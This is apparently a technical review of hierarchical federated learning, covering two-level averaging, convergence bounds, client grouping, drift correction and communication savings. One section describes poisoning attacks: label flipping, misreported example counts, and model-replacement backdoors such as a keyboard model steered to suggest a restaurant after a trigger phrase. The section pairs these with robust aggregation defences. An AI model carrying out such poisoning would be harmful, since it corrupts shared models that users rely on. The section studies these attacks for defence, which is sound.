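# Hierarchical federated learning with edge aggregation: architecture, communication savings and security exposure

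## Federated learning with a middle tier, and the vocabulary of attacks on it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a server. The server averages the copies and sends the average back to the clients. A client may be a phone, a sensor, a car or an organisation such as a hospital.

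In flat federated learning, every client reports to one server. Hierarchical federated learning adds a middle tier of edge servers, each of which averages the models of nearby clients. A distant cloud server averages the edge servers' models less often. Engineers added the tier to reduce communication, but it also adds machines that an attacker can take over and changes which server handles which client's model.

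### One round of federated averaging

The name of the field and its standard algorithm, federated averaging, come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Take a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients, and each of these downloads the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then trains on its own examples by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest), moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, and repeats, often for several passes over its data. It uploads the parameters it ends with. The server then replaces the global model with a weighted average:

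w_new = Σ_k (D_k / D) · w_k

Here w_k is the model from client k, D_k is the number of training examples on that client, and D is the total over all clients in the round. A phone with 300 examples gets three times the weight of a phone with 100. Many systems upload the difference between the new and old parameters instead of the new parameters. The result is the same, and "update" refers to either.

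If each client took a single gradient step on all its data, the average would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Federated averaging gives up this equivalence so that clients can take more local steps between uploads, which should reduce the number of rounds. On phones, communication limits training far more than computation does. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and expected clients to join only a small number of rounds a day, while charging and on unmetered wi-fi.

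The accuracy lost to extra local steps depends on how similar the clients' data are. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples look like random draws from the same pool. Data on real phones are non-IID because each person's messages reflect that person's habits, so the models drift apart during local training, each towards its own user's data. With a middle tier, data can differ both among the clients under one edge server and between the groups under different edge servers, such as phones around a university and phones around a port.

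### Why one distant server becomes a bottleneck

One of the image-recognition networks in that paper has 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.7 MB at four bytes each. A phone that uploads at 1 MB/s needs about seven seconds to send it. A network of 25 million parameters takes 100 seconds, and a thousand such uploads send 100 GB to one data centre each round. The server must also wait for the slowest phone or drop it. The connection between a phone and a remote data centre is slow and unpredictable because it shares congested networks with other traffic.

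*Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses both cloud and edge servers because of a trade-off between connection quality and the number of clients a server can reach. A cloud server can draw on the data of many clients, but its connection to them is poor. An edge server hosted at a base station, the radio mast that connects phones to the network, responds quickly but reaches only the phones in its range, and a model that learns from few clients is worse.

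### Clients, edge servers and the cloud server

In an example system, 1,000 phones connect to 50 base stations, 20 phones to each, and the base stations connect to one data centre. In the usual notation, this system has N = 1,000 clients, L = 50 edge servers and n = 20 clients per edge server. The phones train their models and upload them to their base station over a short radio link. The base station averages the 20 models and sends the result back. It uploads its own model to the data centre only after several of these exchanges, and the data centre then averages 50 models instead of the 1,000 it would average in a flat system. Raw data stay on the phones, and individual phones' models go no further than the base station, so the cloud server receives only averages of 20 models.

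Abad, Ozfatura and colleagues (2019) arrived at much the same design from radio engineering. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning Across Heterogeneous Cellular Networks*, they group phones around small base stations, each of which averages its phones' gradients at every training step. After a fixed number of steps, the small base stations send their models to a macro base station, a larger mast that covers the whole area and acts as the top server, averaging the models across cells. They chose this design because signals travel a shorter distance to a small base station, and because cells that are far enough apart can use the same frequencies at the same time.

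"Hierarchical" is also used more loosely for work in which a server sorts similar clients into clusters and trains a different model for each cluster. *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy* (2022) distinguishes this work from the base-station design. The three-tier system trains one global model and usually groups clients by location.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a different kind of middle layer in Google's design for training on Android phones. Processes called Aggregators each combine the updates from some of the phones in a round, and a Master Aggregator combines their results. The Aggregators are part of Google's own server system and exist only for the length of a task. They keep no model of their own between rounds, and adding their partial sums gives the same total as adding all the updates directly, so the outcome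 is the same as in flat federated learning. With an edge server as Liu and colleagues define it, each group trains a separate model until the cloud server next averages them. The two designs also differ in their exposure to attack, because an Aggregator runs inside one company's data centre, while an edge server can sit at the foot of a radio mast.

Layered servers have since become common. *Totoro+* (2026), a paper on a system for edge devices, lists the frameworks of Meta, LinkedIn, Google, IBM and Apple among designs in which a single master directs many workers, either centrally or through a hierarchy. A hierarchy can also have more than one middle tier. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Networked AI*, Azimi-Abarghouyi, Bennis and Tassiulas (2026) note that real networks already contain gateways, access points, edge servers, regional controllers and data centres, and propose matching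 the number of averaging layers to the number of layers in the network. Most published analyses and attacks, however, concern three-tier systems.

### What an attacker changes, and to what end

The basic scheme assumes that clients train on their real data and submit the true result. Lim, Luong and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* that this assumption may not always be realistic. Poisoning is the general term for attacks in which a client corrupts what goes into the average to damage or steer the model.

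In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples and lets the training software run as usual. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, list the common methods: flipping labels so that pictures of one thing are labelled as another, adding noise, or stamping a small pattern onto images that the attacker wants the model to misread. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything. Google's system checks that a genuine Android device and app are taking part, which gives some protection against compromised phones, but Bonawitz and colleagues do not address the case of a content farm that feeds chosen inputs to phones nobody has tampered with.

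In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly rather than the training data. The attacker fully controls the client and can flip the sign of every number in the update, enlarge the update or send random values. This gives more freedom than data poisoning, because the attacker can directly send any update that bad data could produce. The attacker can also exploit the aggregation weights, because the server multiplies each model by the client's share of the training examples and accepts the client's reported count without checking it. Shi and colleagues built an attack that only misreports this count.

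Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model perform badly on its main task, and operators tend to notice the drop in accuracy. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged but makes the model misbehave when the input contains a chosen trigger, so it is hard to test for without knowing the trigger. The trigger can be a pattern the attacker adds to the input or a naturally occurring feature. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a classifier that labels some green cars as birds but other cars correctly, and a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is".

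A backdoor must survive averaging with the other clients' updates. Suppose 100 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and an attacker who controls one of them wants the global model to become w*. If the attacker submits w* unchanged, the average moves only a hundredth of the way there. The attacker therefore multiplies the difference between w* and the current model by 100 before submitting it. Near the end of training, the other clients' updates are small, so the average lands close to w*. This attack is called model replacement, and its obvious weakness is the size of the submitted update.

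For proofs, researchers prefer to assume Byzantine participants, which may send anything at all, whether through malice or malfunction. The term comes from 1982 work on distributed computing by Lamport and colleagues. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) allow Byzantine machines to know everything about the system and to collude, so a guarantee that holds against them also covers any weaker attacker that fits the same assumptions about the data and the number of Byzantine machines. Researchers usually assume in such proofs that the server is trustworthy. That assumption is hard to apply to a hierarchy, because an edge server is a server to its clients and a participant to the cloud server, and it can be Byzantine in both roles.

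Some threats expose users' data without altering the model. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but its operator extracts as much information as possible from the messages it receives. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a next-word model in which certain parameters each belong to one word and have a non-zero gradient only if the user typed that word. The non-zero entries of a single update therefore reveal which words the user recently typed.

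### Rules that replace the average

Suppose five clients report an update for a single parameter. Four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average to about 1.08. The fifth, an attacker, sends 50.7, which raises the average of all five to 11. The attacker can make the average any value it chooses. For example, it can send −29.3 to make the average −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can control the result in this way under every rule that combines the updates linearly with fixed non-zero weights.

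A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average and limits the pull of outlying updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients for each parameter. In the example the median is 1.1, and it stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth client sends. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With one value cut at each end, the server averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and gets about 1.13. The fraction has to be at least as large as the share of attackers, so the operator needs a rough estimate of how many there are.

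Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, treats each update as a whole. If a server receives m updates and expects at most f of them to be Byzantine, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. With m = 5 and f = 1, each of the five numbers is scored against its two nearest neighbours, and Krum picks 1.0. If the score counted distances to all the updates, one attacker could send a value remote enough to shift the centre of the whole set, and a second could send a value at that new centre, which Krum would then select. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and practitioners tend to prefer it because it discards fewer updates.

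Norm clipping is simpler. The server shrinks any update longer than a maximum length M to that length, keeping its direction, and then averages as usual. With M = 2, the value 50.7 becomes 2 and the average comes to 1.26. The attacker can still shift the average, but only by a limited amount, so clipping directly counters the oversized updates used in model replacement.

Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push the output arbitrarily far. One corrupted input is enough to do this to the average, while the median requires half of them. No rule can have a breakdown point above one half, because the server cannot tell which half of the inputs is honest. Below the breakdown point, the output can still be wrong by an amount that depends partly on the honest clients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine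 Machine Learning*, measure robustness as the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest updates around that average. For a given value of this measure, a wider spread permits a larger error. Non-IID data widen the spread, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones even when the rule works as designed.

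### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual ones. In the version that Bonawitz and colleagues designed for phones in 2016, each client adds random masks to its update, and the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates. An honest-but-curious server then learns that somebody in the group typed a certain word, but not who. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely on comparing individual updates, which the masks hide.

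## How two-level averaging works and why grouping matters

HierFAVG, the three-tier algorithm of Liu and colleagues, keeps the local training and weighted averaging of flat federated learning but averages at two levels. Each edge server averages its clients' models after every κ1 local steps, and the cloud server averages the edge servers' models after every κ2 edge averagings, or once every κ1κ2 local steps. Both intervals affect the speed of training and the final model, as does the choice of which clients share an edge server.

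### HierFAVG line by line

1. Every client starts from the same parameters, w(0).
2. A counter k runs from 1 to K, the total number of local steps. At each value of k, every client takes one gradient step of size η on its own loss.
3. If k is a multiple of κ1, each edge server averages its clients' models, weighting each by the client's number of training examples.
4. If k is not also a multiple of κ1κ2, the edge server sends this average back, and its clients continue from there.
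5. If k is a multiple of κ1κ2, the cloud server averages the L edge models, weighting each by the number of examples in its group. Every client in the system continues from the result.

With κ1 = 6 and κ2 = 10, the edge servers average after steps 6, 12, 18 and so on, and the cloud server averages after step 60.

To put this in a formula, let v_i(k) = w_i(k−1) − η∇F_i(w_i(k−1)) be client i's model straight after its k-th local step, where F_i is the client's loss. The client then carries forward:

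- w_i(k) = v_i(k), if k is not a multiple of κ1
- w_i(k) = Σ_j (D_j / D^ℓ) · v_j(k), summed over the clients j in its own group ℓ, if k is a multiple of κ1 but not of κ1κ2
- w_i(k) = Σ_j (D_j / D) · v_j(k), summed over all N clients, if k is a multiple of κ1κ2

Here D_j is the number of examples on client j, D^ℓ the total in group ℓ and D the total overall. The cloud server receives only L models, but the last line can sum over all clients because the weights multiply to (D^ℓ / D) · (D_j / D^ℓ) = D_j / D. A cloud averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging all the client models directly with these weights, and the middle tier affects training only through the edge averagings between cloud averagings.

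If κ2 = 1, the cloud averages the edge models immediately after every edge averaging, so HierFAVG is the same as flat federated averaging with κ1 local steps. If κ1 is also 1, it reduces to ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data.

When κ1 = 1 and κ2 is above 1, the clients in a group start every step from the same model, so their averaged step is exactly one gradient step on the group's average loss. Each group therefore behaves like a single large client that takes κ2 steps between cloud averagings, which makes this case useful for calculations by hand.

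### Four clients and three ways to pair them

In a simple example, four clients hold equal amounts of data and train a model with one parameter, w. Each client's loss is c(w − a)²/2, where a is the client's best value of w and c is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises away from a. The clients have (c, a) = (2, 0), (1, 4), (2, 8) and (1, 12). Each client's gradient is c(w − a), and the four gradients sum to zero at the optimum, w = Σca / Σc = 32/6 ≈ 5.333.

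With a step size of 0.5, a client with c = 2 moves from w to w − (w − a) = a, its own best value, in one step and stays there. A client with c = 1 covers half the distance to its best value in one step and three quarters in two.

In flat averaging with two local steps, the clients return 0, w/4 + 3, 8 and w/4 + 9. Their average is w/8 + 5, which equals w only at w = 5.714. Training settles there, and further rounds do not move it to 5.333.

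The error comes from how much weight each client's best value gets. After one step, the clients have covered 1, 1/2, 1 and 1/2 of the distance to their own best values. These fractions are the correct weights because they are proportional to the clients' curvatures. After two steps, the fractions are 1, 3/4, 1 and 3/4, so clients 2 and 4 have more weight than before. Their best values average 8, while those of clients 1 and 3 average 4, so the result moves up. In general, each client's weight after κ local steps is 1 − (1 − ηc)^κ, the one-parameter case of a formula for quadratic losses in *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021).

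In a version with two edge servers, clients 1 and 2 share one and clients 3 and 4 share the other. The edge servers average after every step and the cloud averages after every two steps (κ1 = 1, κ2 = 2). One edge round takes the first group from w to w/4 + 1 and the second to w/4 + 7. A second edge round takes them to w/16 + 1.25 and w/16 + 8.75. The cloud average is then w/16 + 5, so training settles at 5.333, the true optimum.

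If clients 1 and 3 share an edge server instead, their group's model is 4 after every edge round. The model for clients 2 and 4 goes from w to w/2 + 4 after the first edge round and to w/4 + 6 after the second. The cloud average is w/8 + 5, the same expression as in flat averaging, so training again converges to 5.714. This grouping uses twice as many averaging steps but gets no closer to the optimum.

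Each group acts as one large client here, so the curvature of its average loss determines the result. Groups {1,2} and {3,4} both have curvature 1.5, so two steps distort their weights equally and the balance between them stays correct. Groups {1,3} and {2,4} have curvatures 2 and 1, so their weights are distorted unequally, and the original problem recurs at the cloud server with two clients instead of four.

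Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, derived the general form of this error for flat averaging. For small steps, the distance between the optimum and the point where training settles is roughly

η(κ − 1)/2 × (covariance of curvature and gradient across clients, at the optimum) / (mean curvature)

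The error vanishes if clients take one local step, or if they all have the same curvature, however much their best values differ. In the example, the gradients at the optimum are 10.67, 1.33, −5.33 and −6.67, and the covariance is 1.33. At a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts an error of 0.044, and the exact error is 0.048. The result holds for smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with curvature that stays above a positive minimum) and small steps, at most 0.25 for these four clients. This version also assumes exact gradients. Mangold and colleagues show that random mini-batches add another bias unless the losses are quadratic.

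A covariance across clients splits into a part within groups and a part between them. Edge averaging at every step removes the effect of the within-group part. The covariance of 1.33 lies entirely within groups for {1,2} and {3,4}, and entirely between groups for {1,3} and {2,4}. The edge averaging has to be that frequent, because with κ1 = 2 even the good grouping, {1,2} and {3,4}, settles at 5.714, whatever the value of κ2.

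In *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, Molly Wang (2026) derived the exact worst case for this kind of error, assuming quadratic losses and gradients without noise. For curvatures between 1 and 2, two steps of size 0.5, and gradients at the optimum as large as those in the example, the worst-case error is 0.99. The four clients produce an error of 0.38. Smaller steps reduce the error but slow training.

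### The 2019 bound

Real models do not have quadratic losses, so convergence proofs use general measures of how far the clients disagree. Liu and colleagues defined two such measures. Within-edge divergence, δ, bounds the distance between a client's gradient and the average gradient of its edge group. Between-edge divergence, Δ, bounds the distance between a group's average gradient and the global gradient. Both are data-weighted averages over the system, and both bounds must hold at every w.

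The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which a central machine does gradient descent on all the data, restarting from the real model after each cloud averaging. The further the two runs can drift apart between cloud averagings, the weaker the guarantee. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly gradients change as w changes. For convex losses, the part of the drift due to Δ grows like (1 + ηβ)^(κ1κ2), and the part due to δ grows like (1 + ηβ)^κ1 multiplied by a quadratic in κ2. With ηβ = 0.1, κ1 = 6 and κ2 = 10, the exponential is about 304 in the Δ part and 1.8 in the δ part. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the δ part also becomes exponential in κ1κ2.

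For a fixed κ1κ2, a smaller κ1 gives less drift. If the groups have similar data, so that Δ is near zero, the cloud server can average much less often with little added drift.

Liu and colleagues tested how the frequency of edge and cloud averaging affects training on handwritten digits, using 5 edge servers and 50 clients that each held a single digit. Each edge server had clients for all ten digits in one arrangement and for only five in the other. With cloud averaging fixed at every 60 local steps, the model reached a given accuracy in fewer passes over the data when edge averaging was more frequent, in both arrangements. With the number of local steps between edge averages (κ1) fixed at 60, raising the number of edge averages per cloud average (κ2) made almost no difference when each group had all ten digits, but slowed training when each had five.

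The theorems assume that the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate, and that clients compute gradients on all their data at every step, which is a lot of computation for a phone. With a fixed step size, the theorems guarantee only that training gets close to a solution, consistent with the 5.714 in the example. The step size has to shrink over time to guarantee convergence.

### Splitting the divergence

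Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Why Local Aggregation Helps*, replaced this with a simpler bound that also covers mini-batches. Their starting point is an identity familiar from the analysis of variance. With divergence measured as a mean squared distance,

global divergence = between-edge divergence + within-edge divergence

The total on the left depends only on the clients. Grouping determines how that total divides between the two terms on the right, so a grouping that lowers one term must raise the other.

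For equal groups, and for the mean squared gradient over T local steps (a standard measure of progress on non-convex losses), the bound is

2(F_0 − F*)/(ηT) + ηβσ²/N
+ (80/3) η²β²σ² [κ1κ2 (L − 1)/N + κ1 (N − L)/N]
+ 40 η²β² [(κ1κ2)² ε_b² + κ1² ε_w²]

F_0 is the starting loss, F* is the lowest possible loss, σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradients, and ε_b² and ε_w² are upper bounds on the between-edge and within-edge divergence. The first line is the bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The second line comes from mini-batch noise between averagings, and the third from non-IID data. Wang and colleagues write G for κ1κ2 and I for κ1, so their divergence terms contain G² and I².

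Flat averaging every κ1κ2 steps would multiply the entire divergence by (κ1κ2)². Hierarchical averaging multiplies only the between-edge part by that factor and the rest by κ1². With κ1 = 6 and κ2 = 10, the factors are 3,600 and 36, so grouping clients in a way that moves divergence inside the groups reduces its weight by a factor of 100. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the grouping with the smallest between-edge divergence.

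In their comparison, the 2019 bound has a term B^(κ1κ2), with B above 2, where the new bound has a square. Part of this improvement comes from the step size η, which the new theorem requires to be below about 0.2/(κ1κ2β). At steps that small, the factor (1 + ηβ)^(κ1κ2) cannot exceed about 1.23, so the old exponential would not grow large either. The stronger gains are that the within-edge term no longer contains κ2 and that clients can use mini-batches. The theorem still needs smooth losses, mini-batch noise of limited variance, and upper bounds on divergence that hold at every w.

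**Random grouping.** An operator who knows nothing about the clients' data can assign them at random to groups of equal size. On average, the between-edge part is then at most (L − 1)/(N − 1) of the global divergence. For N = 1,000 phones and L = 50 base stations, that is 49/999, or about 5%. With κ1 = 6 and κ2 = 10, the overall factor on the divergence term is 0.049 × 3,600 + 0.951 × 36 ≈ 211, the same as for flat averaging every 14.5 steps. The phones' models still go to the cloud server only every 60 steps.

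Under random grouping, the upper bound for the hierarchy always lies between the bounds for flat averaging every κ1 steps and every κ1κ2 steps, a pattern Wang and colleagues call a "sandwich". More groups move the hierarchy's bound closer to the worse of the two, because each group then averages fewer clients. Actual training runs don't have to follow this pattern, since it applies only to the upper bounds.

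In image-recognition experiments with two groups and non-IID data, averaging at the edge every 5 steps and at the cloud every 50 performed better than flat averaging every 50 steps, worse than flat averaging every 5, and about as well as flat averaging every 10. Averaging at the edge every 2 steps and at the cloud every 200 did better still, with a twentieth as many cloud averagings as the flat system that averaged every 10 steps. Grouping also mattered, since groups with nearly identical data mixtures did as well as groups with very different mixtures when the dissimilar groups averaged at the edge twice as often.

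### Where the bound and the example disagree

The four clients can form pairs in three ways, and the recommendation to minimise between-edge divergence does not sort them correctly:

| Groups | Curvature of each group | Between-edge divergence at the optimum | Training settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.333 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 2 and 1 | 7.1 | 5.714 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 1.5 and 1.5 | 36.0 | 5.333 |

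The global divergence at the optimum is 47.1, and the three between-edge divergences average a third of that, as the random-grouping formula predicts for L = 2 and N = 4. But the grouping with by far the largest between-edge divergence ends at the optimum, even though a grouping with a fifth of that divergence does not.

The example does not contradict the bound, which limits the worst-case error but does not predict the error of a particular system. The example also violates two of the bound's conditions. The step size of 0.5 is about ten times too large, and the divergence is unbounded because, with groups {1,3} and {2,4}, each group's gradient differs from the global one by w/2, which grows with w.

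Newer theory for flat federated learning no longer requires a bound on client disagreement at every w, and it takes curvature into account again. The rates in *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) depend on second-order heterogeneity, a constant τ that measures how far the clients' curvatures differ. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (2026) shows that the disagreement along the training path is at most of order τ²B² + ζ², where B bounds the starting distance from the optimum and ζ measures the disagreement at the optimum. A version for hierarchies would presumably separate curvature differences within groups from those between them, as the example does.

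The two criteria often agree when choosing groups. If every edge group has the same mixture of data, all groups have the same average loss, and therefore the same gradients and curvature. When geography fixes the groups and no grouping makes them alike, a small between-edge divergence is a sensible target, but it does not guarantee a small error. Methods for assigning clients to edge servers also have to consider the quality of each connection.

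### Correcting the drift at both levels

Grouping and frequent averaging limit the drift between models. A different approach is to cancel it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Multi-Timescale Gradient Correction*, add two correction terms to every local step, so that client i in group j computes

w_i ← w_i − η(∇F_i(w_i) + z_i + y_j)

The term z_i estimates the group's average gradient minus the client's own, and y_j estimates the global gradient minus the group's. If both estimates are exact, the three terms in the brackets add up to the global gradient, and every client updates its model as if it had all the clients' data. At the optimum of the four-client example with groups {1,2} and {3,4}, client 1's gradient is 10.67 and its group's average is 6. So z_1 = −4.67 and y = −6, the three terms add up to zero, and client 1's model doesn't change.

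Clients communicate only at intervals, so they can't know the current group and global gradients and must infer them from how far the models have moved. After each edge round, client i adds (w_i − group average)/(κ1η) to z_i, where w_i is the model it has just submitted. After each cloud round, edge server j adds (group model − global model)/(κ1κ2η) to y_j and sends the new value to its clients. The corrections sum to zero within each group and across groups, so they stop the individual models from drifting apart without changing the average of a single step. With one group and one edge round per cloud round, the method reduces to SCAFFOLD, an established correction method for flat federated learning.

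The convergence bound of Fang and colleagues contains no divergence term. It requires smooth losses and unbiased mini-batch gradients with bounded variance, but no assumption about how similar the clients are. However, the step size must be at most 1/(40κ1κ2β), and the proof covers only two levels of averaging. The proof also assumes that clients reset z_i at the start of every cloud round using newly exchanged gradients. In the experiments, clients reset it to zero instead, so the tested algorithm is slightly simpler than the one in the proof.

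Those experiments used 100 clients in 10 groups and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Fang and colleagues counted the cloud rounds needed to reach 80% accuracy, with averages over three runs. For κ1 = 20 and κ2 = 10 the results were:

| Where the data are non-IID | No correction | Within-edge only (z) | Between-edge only (y) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups | 144.3 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 45.7 |
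| Between groups | 246.0 | 92.3 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| Both | 363.0 | 141.7 | 83.7 | 52.7 |

As expected, each correction helps most where the data differ most. The within-edge correction also cuts the number of rounds from 246 to 92 when the clients in each group have IID data, and the reason for this is less obvious. Possibly it is because these clients still hold different random samples and train on different mini-batches, so their models drift apart a little.

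The advantage of using both corrections grows with the interval between cloud averagings. With κ2 = 30 and both kinds of non-IID data, plain hierarchical averaging had not reached 80% after 500 cloud rounds, while the version with both corrections reached it in 19.6 rounds. The longer interval reduced communication with the cloud server but not computation on the devices. Each cloud round contained 600 local steps instead of 200, so each client took about 11,800 steps in total, compared with 10,500 with κ2 = 10.

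### Deeper and less regular hierarchies

Some of the theory for hierarchies assumes IID data and therefore reaches different conclusions about grouping. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Quantization* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that grows only linearly with the averaging intervals. They concluded that, for fixed numbers of clients and edge servers, the assignment of clients to servers does not affect convergence. Their proof treats every client's mini-batch gradient as an unbiased estimate of the global gradient, which sets both kinds of divergence to zero and removes the reason grouping would matter. They acknowledge this and expect a quadratic term for non-IID data.

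The linear bound does isolate another benefit of the edge tier. Mini-batch noise makes models wander even when all clients have the same data, and edge averaging cancels some of it. Without compression, this noise contributes in proportion to

(κ1 − 1) + (L/N) κ1(κ2 − 1)

With 1,000 clients, 50 edge servers and 60 local steps per cloud round, the expression is 59 with no intermediate averaging, 7.7 with κ1 = 6, and 2.95 with κ1 = 1. Quantization (sending rounded numbers to save bandwidth) can reverse this ordering. If the rounding is coarse enough, each edge averaging adds more error than it removes, so averaging less often is better.

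*A Generalized Hierarchical Federated Learning Framework with Theoretical Guarantees* (Azimi-Abarghouyi and Fischione, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of layers and to groups of unequal size. Each extra layer adds a term to the expression above. Suppose 5 regional servers sit between the 50 edge servers and the cloud server, and the 60 steps are divided into 6 local steps, 5 edge rounds and 2 regional rounds. The noise factor then falls from 7.7 to 6.35, because the regional servers average larger sets of clients halfway through. If computation takes far longer than communication and the models are uncompressed, the best schedule puts all the repetition at the top layer and has every lower layer average after every step.

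Rounding errors accumulate across layers. If every layer's quantizer has relative error variance q, the main noise term grows by a factor of (1 + q) per layer. Errors made near the devices also pass through every later averaging step, so Azimi-Abarghouyi and Fischione recommend the finest rounding at the bottom layer, where bandwidth is usually scarcest. Unequal group sizes affect only the largest permissible step size, and only with quantization.

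This theory also assumes that each device's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the global one. Azimi-Abarghouyi and Fischione report high accuracy in experiments with uneven data and hierarchies of up to six layers, but their theorem does not explain that result. The older paper by Wang and colleagues goes further for non-IID data in deep hierarchies. It splits the divergence at every level and proves the sandwich result for any number of levels, with the bound lying between those for flat averaging at the shortest and longest intervals. For simplicity, that theorem assumes that all servers at a level have the same number of members and that clients are assigned at random.

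Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues argue that too few layers in a hierarchy overload the servers, while too many add delays and distortion without a matching benefit. They offer this as a design principle and do not prove it.

Real coverage areas also overlap, which breaks the assumption that each client belongs to exactly one group. *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking* (2026) compares a standard hierarchy with one that includes clients in range of several edge servers, and varies the data within and between groups separately. Even when data was distributed alike across the edge servers, one of the two non-IID settings within groups slowed training significantly.

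## What the edge tier saves on each link

The near link connects a client to its edge server, and the far link connects the edge server to the cloud server. Traffic on the far link falls because the cloud server receives L models instead of N and receives them less often. Traffic on the near link can rise because clients upload after every edge round. The overall saving therefore depends on the resources needed to send a model over each link and on how often the flat system used for comparison averages models.

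### Counting the traffic

Suppose a model takes up M bytes. In flat federated learning with averaging every P local steps, the cloud server receives N·M/P bytes per local step. In a hierarchy it receives L·M/(κ1κ2). The far link therefore carries less traffic by a factor of

(N/L) × (κ1κ2/P)

The first part is the saving from fewer senders, and the second is the saving from fewer cloud rounds.

In their 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with 50 clients and 5 edge servers. The network has 5,852,170 parameters, or 23.4 MB at four bytes each. With κ1 = 5 and κ2 = 10, the uploads over 50 local steps are:

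| | Flat, averaging every 50 steps | Flat, averaging every 5 steps | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads per client | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Near link, all clients | 1.17 GB | 11.7 GB | 11.7 GB |
| Far link | 1.17 GB | 11.7 GB | 117 MB |

The flat columns assume that clients reach the cloud server through the same base stations, so their models cross both links. Downloads add traffic in the other direction, although a base station can broadcast one copy to all its clients. Secure aggregation would also add some traffic.

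The far link carries 10 times less traffic than in one flat system and 100 times less than in the other. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the three systems make different progress per step. Under the convergence bound from the previous section, the hierarchy with random grouping matches a flat system that averages about every 15 steps. Compared with that system, the far link carries about 33 times less traffic, but each client uploads three times as often.

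Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on prices. Let an upload over the far link cost 1 and an upload over the near link cost p. Over 50 steps, the hierarchy costs 500p + 5 and flat averaging every 50 steps costs 50p + 50. The hierarchy is cheaper only if p is below 0.1. For equal groups and a flat system with P = κ1κ2, the general condition is

p < (1 − 1/n)/(κ2 − 1)

A low assumed weight for messages on the near link can therefore produce a very large saving. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) gives a message to a nearby hub a weight of 0.05 and a message from the hub to the server a weight of 1. With these weights, an algorithm that makes many local exchanges for each global one reached 70% accuracy with 94.87% less weighted communication than LocalGD, a standard flat method. Without hubs, the same algorithm used 74.36%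 less communication than LocalGD, so much of the saving comes from the algorithm.

When κ2 = 1, the only saving comes from having fewer senders. *Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models* (Wu, 2026) simulates 43 wearable heart monitors that report to 10 home hubs, each of which forwards one average per round. The cloud server receives 10 models instead of 43, a reduction of 76.7%. Total communication rises by 23%, however, because the paper's own formula for both links gives 53 model transfers in each direction per round, against 43 without hubs. Wu nevertheless presents the 76.7% as a reduction in total communication. The model has 669 one-byte parameters, so the hubs save the cloud server only about 22 KB per round, which would hardly justify installing them.

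### Training time and battery use

Liu and colleagues also estimated how long training takes and how much energy each client uses. They gave each client pictures from two of ten classes and assigned clients to edge servers at random. They calculated the network delays from a radio model and did not measure them. One local step takes 4 seconds and 0.4 joules. One upload to the edge server takes 33 seconds and 16.5 joules. They assumed that a transfer to the cloud takes ten times as long as one to the edge, or 330 seconds. One cloud round then takes

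4κ1κ2 + 33κ2 + 330 seconds

and costs each client 0.4κ1κ2 + 16.5κ2 joules.

With cloud averaging fixed at every 50 steps, the reported time to reach 70% accuracy fell from 109,800 seconds for flat learning to 49,350 seconds with κ1 = 5 and κ2 = 10. Energy per client rose from 7,118 to 13,135 joules.

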